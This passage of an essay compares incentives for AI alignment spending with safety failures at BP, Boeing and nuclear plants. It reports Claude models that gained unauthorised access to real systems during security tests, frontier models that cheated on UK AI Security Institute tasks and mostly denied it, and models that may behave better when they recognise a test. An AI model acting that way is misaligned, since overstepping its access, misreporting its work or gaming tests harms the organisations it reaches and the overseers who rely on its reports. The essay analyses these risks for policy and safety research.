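AI companies also replace their models every few months, whereas a distillation tower may run for decades. In its earlier review of Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) based its confidence partly on weeks of use without a major incident. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also treats experience with earlier models as evidence about newer ones, but it acknowledges that relevant abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow.

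Sometimes a record shows few problems because nobody has looked closely. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that Anthropic disclosed a gap in its filters against chemical and biological misuse that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. Equifax took even longer to notice its expired certificate.

### What AI companies disclose about spending

No AI company is known to publish how much it spends on alignment each year. Researchers therefore cannot compare this spending between companies, as the South Korean government did with security spending at telecom operators, or track it over time, as A.T. Kearney did with maintenance spending at Texas City.

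OpenAI made the best-known commitment in July 2023, when it set up a "superalignment" team and promised the team 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 both of the team's leaders resigned and OpenAI disbanded the team. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received anything close to the promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more computing power.

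Those accounts came mostly from one side of a dispute. But even if OpenAI had kept its promise, the team's share could have become very small. If the company's computing power doubled every year, 20% of the 2023 amount would be 1.25% of the total four years later.

Anthropic has begun publishing financial information because it plans to sell shares to the public. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October, describes a legal duty to balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people the company affects and the long-term benefit of humanity. According to Fortune, Anthropic's filing of 2 November disclosed an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. The same computers can train a product or test it for misalignment, so the total doesn't show how much goes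 to safety. If alignment work used between 1% and 10% of it, that would be about $9 billion to $90 billion.

When the policy advocate Nathan Calvin criticised Anthropic, Amodei replied with a list of safety steps that had been costly for the company. They include the delay to Mythos, strict filters on biological questions, support for a Californian AI safety law, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and a gift of 5% of the company's stock to a public benefit fund. These steps are evidence that Anthropic will give up money for what it considers the public good. But most of them aren't alignment research, and they don't show how much alignment research the company funds.

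Few companies in any industry, including AI, track what they spend on safety. Without accounts to check, claims of underinvestment in alignment have to rest on companies' incentives and behaviour.

### A remedy that doesn't exist yet

BP could have connected the drum at Texas City to a flare at any time, using ordinary engineering, but nobody yet knows how to make a very capable AI system reliably safe. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, calls the danger of losing control of AI an open scientific problem, with no settled way even to measure it. A company might therefore double its alignment budget and gain little, so low spending could be a reasonable choice.

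Uncertainty about whether research will succeed reduces what a company should pay for it, but not to zero. Suppose a disaster would cost a company $100 billion and a new method would cut the chance of that disaster from 2% to 1%. The method would be worth $1 billion, so a research project with a one-in-ten chance of finding it would be worth $100 million. The company should fund the project if it costs $50 million.

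Many precautions also don't depend on new research. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The models' instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access, but a setup mistake had connected them to the real internet. Checking the connection would have been a routine precaution, like checking for the four bolts on Boeing's door plug.

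A company without a remedy can also wait, which BP had less need to do. So this difference weakens the case for spending more on research but strengthens the case for accepting delay.

### Alignment work that improves the product

Customers will pay for an AI agent that follows instructions and doesn't delete their colleagues' files, whereas the flare would have earned BP nothing on an ordinary day. Published alignment research can also attract staff and improve a company's reputation. Signal-jamming is less of a danger for this work, because managers have little reason to cut what investors and customers can see.

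This part of alignment resembles maintenance at a nuclear reactor, where the owner also gains from avoiding shutdowns. The seven models with the lowest cheating rates in Gray Swan's test all came from OpenAI and Anthropic, perhaps partly because both companies sell agents to businesses that would notice the cheating. But customers' influence has limits, since other companies sell models that cheat in more than half of the test runs.

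Companies are also rewarded only for fixing failures that customers notice. Suppose $100 million spent on everyday reliability brings in $300 million of extra revenue, while $100 million spent on rare, hidden failures would save society $1 billion but bring in no revenue. A company that cares only about profit will fund only the first project, and could truthfully report $100 million of alignment spending. Similarly, BP raised maintenance spending at Texas City by a third without fixing the blowdown drum.

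Because alignment has commercial value, it is reasonable to expect some spending on it, perhaps a lot. But that value gives little reason to expect spending to prevent the most harmful failures, particularly if a dangerous model behaved well for as long as people could correct it.

### Pricing a disaster that hasn't happened

Airlines and their insurers can estimate the risk of a crash from past crashes. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, so a manager who asks for more alignment spending can't calculate what it would save.

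The incidents of 2026 are a record of near misses, but they are hard to turn into a probability. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts of security tests in which it thought Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents, or one in 47,000. It later found a fourth in transcripts that the first search had missed. It then searched about 481 million transcripts of many kinds and found no others as serious. Four in 481 million is one in 120 million, about 2,500 times lower than the first rate, presumably because the model had no opportunity to break into anything in most of the extra transcripts. A useful rate would count only occasions when the model could have done harm, and those are difficult to identify.

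People also disagree about what the incidents mean. Mowshowitz quotes Calvin's complaint about a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were better explained by a badly configured test than by bad goals in its models. Anthropic later retreated from this explanation. Both explanations could be partly true, but Tinsley and colleagues' experiments suggest that the choice between them matters, because people take fewer precautions when they see a near miss as a sign that nothing was seriously wrong.

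Companies can use leading indicators instead, such as tests of whether a model has reached a dangerous level of ability. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from AI speeding up AI research had been low in July, but said Anthropic's models might already have passed the company's early warning threshold. An overdue inspection can serve the same purpose at a refinery, but engineers know much more about how corroded pipes fail than anyone knows about how an AI system might escape control.

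A company with an accident record may still use it badly. The oil industry had 42,000 wells to learn from, but the average across them was a poor guide to the risk at Macondo. Deepwater drilling is probably the closest match to AI alignment, because the most dangerous wells had only a short history of their own.

### Harm greater than a company's assets

BP paid about $65 billion for Deepwater Horizon and survived. An AI catastrophe could do far more damage than any company could pay for, which would make even a rich developer judgment-proof in Shavell's sense. Suppose a developer with $1 trillion in assets could cause $50 trillion of harm. Even under a law that made it fully liable, it could lose only $1 trillion, or 2% of the harm, and it would lose no more if the harm were ten times as large.

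Nuclear power has faced this problem too. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps the industry's liability for a radioactive release at a level based on the insurance available to it. Kierans and colleagues note that the arrangement can get money to victims quickly but doesn't limit the damage an accident might do. They suggest offering AI companies a cap in return for certified safety practices. The offer might persuade companies to accept inspection, but a cap also gives them less reason to be careful, so it would work only if the inspectors could recognise good practice.

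An AI company's leaders and their families could be among the victims, which gives the leaders a personal reason to be careful that BP's executives in London didn't have. But the harm to them and their families would be only a tiny part of the total. If we value a life at $10 million, cutting the chance of human extinction by 0.1 percentage points is worth $10,000 to one executive and $80 trillion to eight billion people. Having their own lives at stake also didn't help the crew of the Deepwater Horizon recognise the danger.

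Aviation became safer partly because investigators studied each crash and airlines changed their practices. In the worst case for AI, where people permanently lose control of it, nobody may be able to investigate. Smaller failures might come first and teach developers enough to prevent this, as the Hugging Face break-in taught OpenAI something about its test environments, but that depends on later failures resembling earlier ones. Even companies that survive a disaster can learn too narrow a lesson, as Boeing did after the MAX crashes.

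### Results that rivals can copy

A refinery that replaces its corroded pipes gets all the benefit, but if an AI company publishes a better way to align its models, every other developer can use it for free. Suppose a project costs $100 million and would cut the expected losses of each of five developers by $40 million. Together they would gain $200 million, but no single developer would gain enough to cover the cost.

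A strong counterargument is that a company may want its rivals to copy its safety work, because a disaster caused by a competitor's model could hurt everyone or lead governments to shut down the whole industry. If our developer would gain another $70 million from its rivals being safer, the project becomes worthwhile. Amodei describes Anthropic's strategy as a "race to the top", in which a company at the forefront shows that responsible development is possible and others follow.

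Companies don't yet share enough to get the full benefit of this. Cotra writes that legal and social barriers make private sharing difficult, so researchers learn about rivals' safety work mainly from their publications, which usually leave out the practical details. Safety evidence can also contain commercial secrets. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster.

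Computer security is the closest match to AI alignment research. One firm's protection can make others safer, as in Lelarge's network models, and firms share some warnings but withhold others. In older industries, knowledge can be copied even though equipment can't. For example, Transocean could have sent its presentation about its North Sea near miss to the Deepwater Horizon at almost no cost.

### Leaders who say it is dangerous

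Senior managers at BP and Boeing lacked important facts about the dangers they were responsible for, whereas the leaders of AI companies have spoken publicly for years about the dangers of their own products. If these leaders still spend too little on alignment, failure to see the risk is a weaker explanation than it was at BP.

Their openness has become less consistent as the money at stake has grown. State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026) reports that researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September over the risks of AI and that the company's alignment science lead agreed with him. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) found that the prospectus filed in October mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and played down the company's willingness to pay for safety.

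If Mowshowitz's reading is right, the company may expect investors to see safety spending as a cost. This would be closer to an externality, because investors would pay for the precautions while everyone shared the benefit. The problem in Stein's model is slightly different, because investors there would approve of the spending if they could see it. The founders will control 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters, which should protect them from investors who want quick profits. But they may still care about the share price if they plan to sell shares, raise more money or pay employees in stock.

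People can also know about a danger in general without knowing which decision will cause it. Refinery managers at Texas City feared a catastrophe but hadn't understood that liquid could shoot out of the blowdown stack. AI executives could similarly fear losing control of AI and still fail to notice that a test environment is connected to the internet.

AI companies also have an argument for continuing that BP's managers lacked. If one careful company stops and its rivals don't, the technology may arrive almost as soon, with less careful people in charge of it. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic is willing to embed outside evaluators on its own but wants other steps to slow development to apply to the whole industry. Calvin criticizes Anthropic for dropping earlier commitments to slow down or stop by itself from a new version of its safety policy. Refusing to slow down alone could be reasonable,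 or it could be an excuse that every competitor uses. The way to tell is to look at whether a company takes precautions that don't slow it down much, such as better monitoring, because competition is a poor reason to neglect those.

### Models that may recognise a test

Inspecting a pipe doesn't change how corroded it is, but an AI model may behave better if it can tell that someone is testing it. The company's risk report lists this possibility among its limitations, and Cotra says it is hard to know whether training has made models safer or has only taught them to do well on published tests.

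A model can also hide what it has done. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that five leading models all cheated on security tasks given by the UK's AI Security Institute, and that most didn't admit it when asked.

Passing a safety test is much weaker evidence that a model is safe if dangerous models can recognise the test. Suppose a safe model always passes and a dangerous one fails 90% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is safe by 10. If the dangerous model recognises the test 80% of the time and behaves well whenever it does, it fails only 18% of the time, and a pass multiplies the odds by just 1.22.

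The opposite mistake, taking a real situation for a test, is also dangerous. In Anthropic's incidents, models that had been told they were in a simulation attacked real systems. A model that makes this mistake may do things it would otherwise avoid, so making models suspect they are being tested isn't a safe solution either.

Computer security is a much better guide here than refinery maintenance, because attackers also hide from the people looking for them and change their methods. Its experience suggests keeping test questions private, as Gray Swan does so that developers can't train on them, and searching records of real use instead of relying only on tests. Searching also has limits, because a reviewer might share the faults of the model it is checking. Anthropic's wide search used Claude itself to review 9.2 million suspicious transcripts.

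People in older industries also behave differently for inspectors. Managers can tidy a plant before an audit or withhold a bad test result, as Boeing did. AI adds a new problem because the system being inspected might itself behave differently.

### Inspectors who need an invitation

An airline can't fly a new type of plane until a regulator approves it. A nuclear regulator can shut down an unsafe reactor, and Hausman thought this power was important for safety. Outside reviews of AI companies, by contrast, have mostly depended on the companies' consent.

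For METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal risk report, and Anthropic had the right to veto publication. Anthropic removed nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions, but a company that expected a harsh verdict could have removed material or blocked the review. METR got far more access for its November assessments, but the company then removed much of the evidence from the public version.

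In September Amodei promised to give outside evaluators continuing access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answered that METR had too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic could take away any authority it had. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor for finding a problem.

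However, compulsory inspection has a mixed record, since regulators approved both the MAX and Macondo's deep plug. A government inspector who didn't understand AI might add little to METR's work. Cotra thinks much of the discussion about verifying companies' safety claims is premature, because the claims are too vague to check and someone first has to produce better evidence.

AI developers already face some legal constraints. Kierans and colleagues point out that European law places duties on developers of the most capable general-purpose models. American courts can also find a company negligent even if it took the same precautions as its competitors. In a 1932 case, a tugboat had no working radio receiver, which was normal at the time. The court compared the low cost of a radio with the value of the lost cargo and held that the owner should have had one. An AI company that skips an inexpensive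 precaution could face the same argument, but only if someone survives to sue and the company can pay damages.

### The closest match on each point

No single industry matches AI on every point. Computer security is the closest match on the most points, because it also involves opponents that adapt, failures nobody notices and protection that also benefits others. It is a poor match on the size of the possible harm, where nuclear power is closer.

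| Point of comparison | Closest match | What is different about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Pressure to finish quickly | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies release new models every few months |
| Reliance on what is easy to count | BP Texas City | Small failures may predict large ones better |
| A quiet record | Computer security | Today's models may be too weak to cause the worst harm |
| No complete remedy | Computer security | Researchers understand the basic problem less well |
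| Safety work that also earns money | Nuclear reactors | Customers may never notice the most dangerous failures |
| Too few accidents to price the risk | Deepwater drilling | The worst kind of accident has never happened |
| Harm greater than a company's assets | Nuclear power | There may be no recovery afterwards |
| Benefits that spread to rivals | Computer security | Safety evidence can reveal how to build better models |
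| People who know of the danger and continue | Managers at Texas City | Top executives warn about it in public |
| Tests that miss hidden behaviour | Computer security | The product itself may recognise the test |
| Dependence on the company's own checks | Boeing 737 MAX | Companies can limit what outsiders see and publish |
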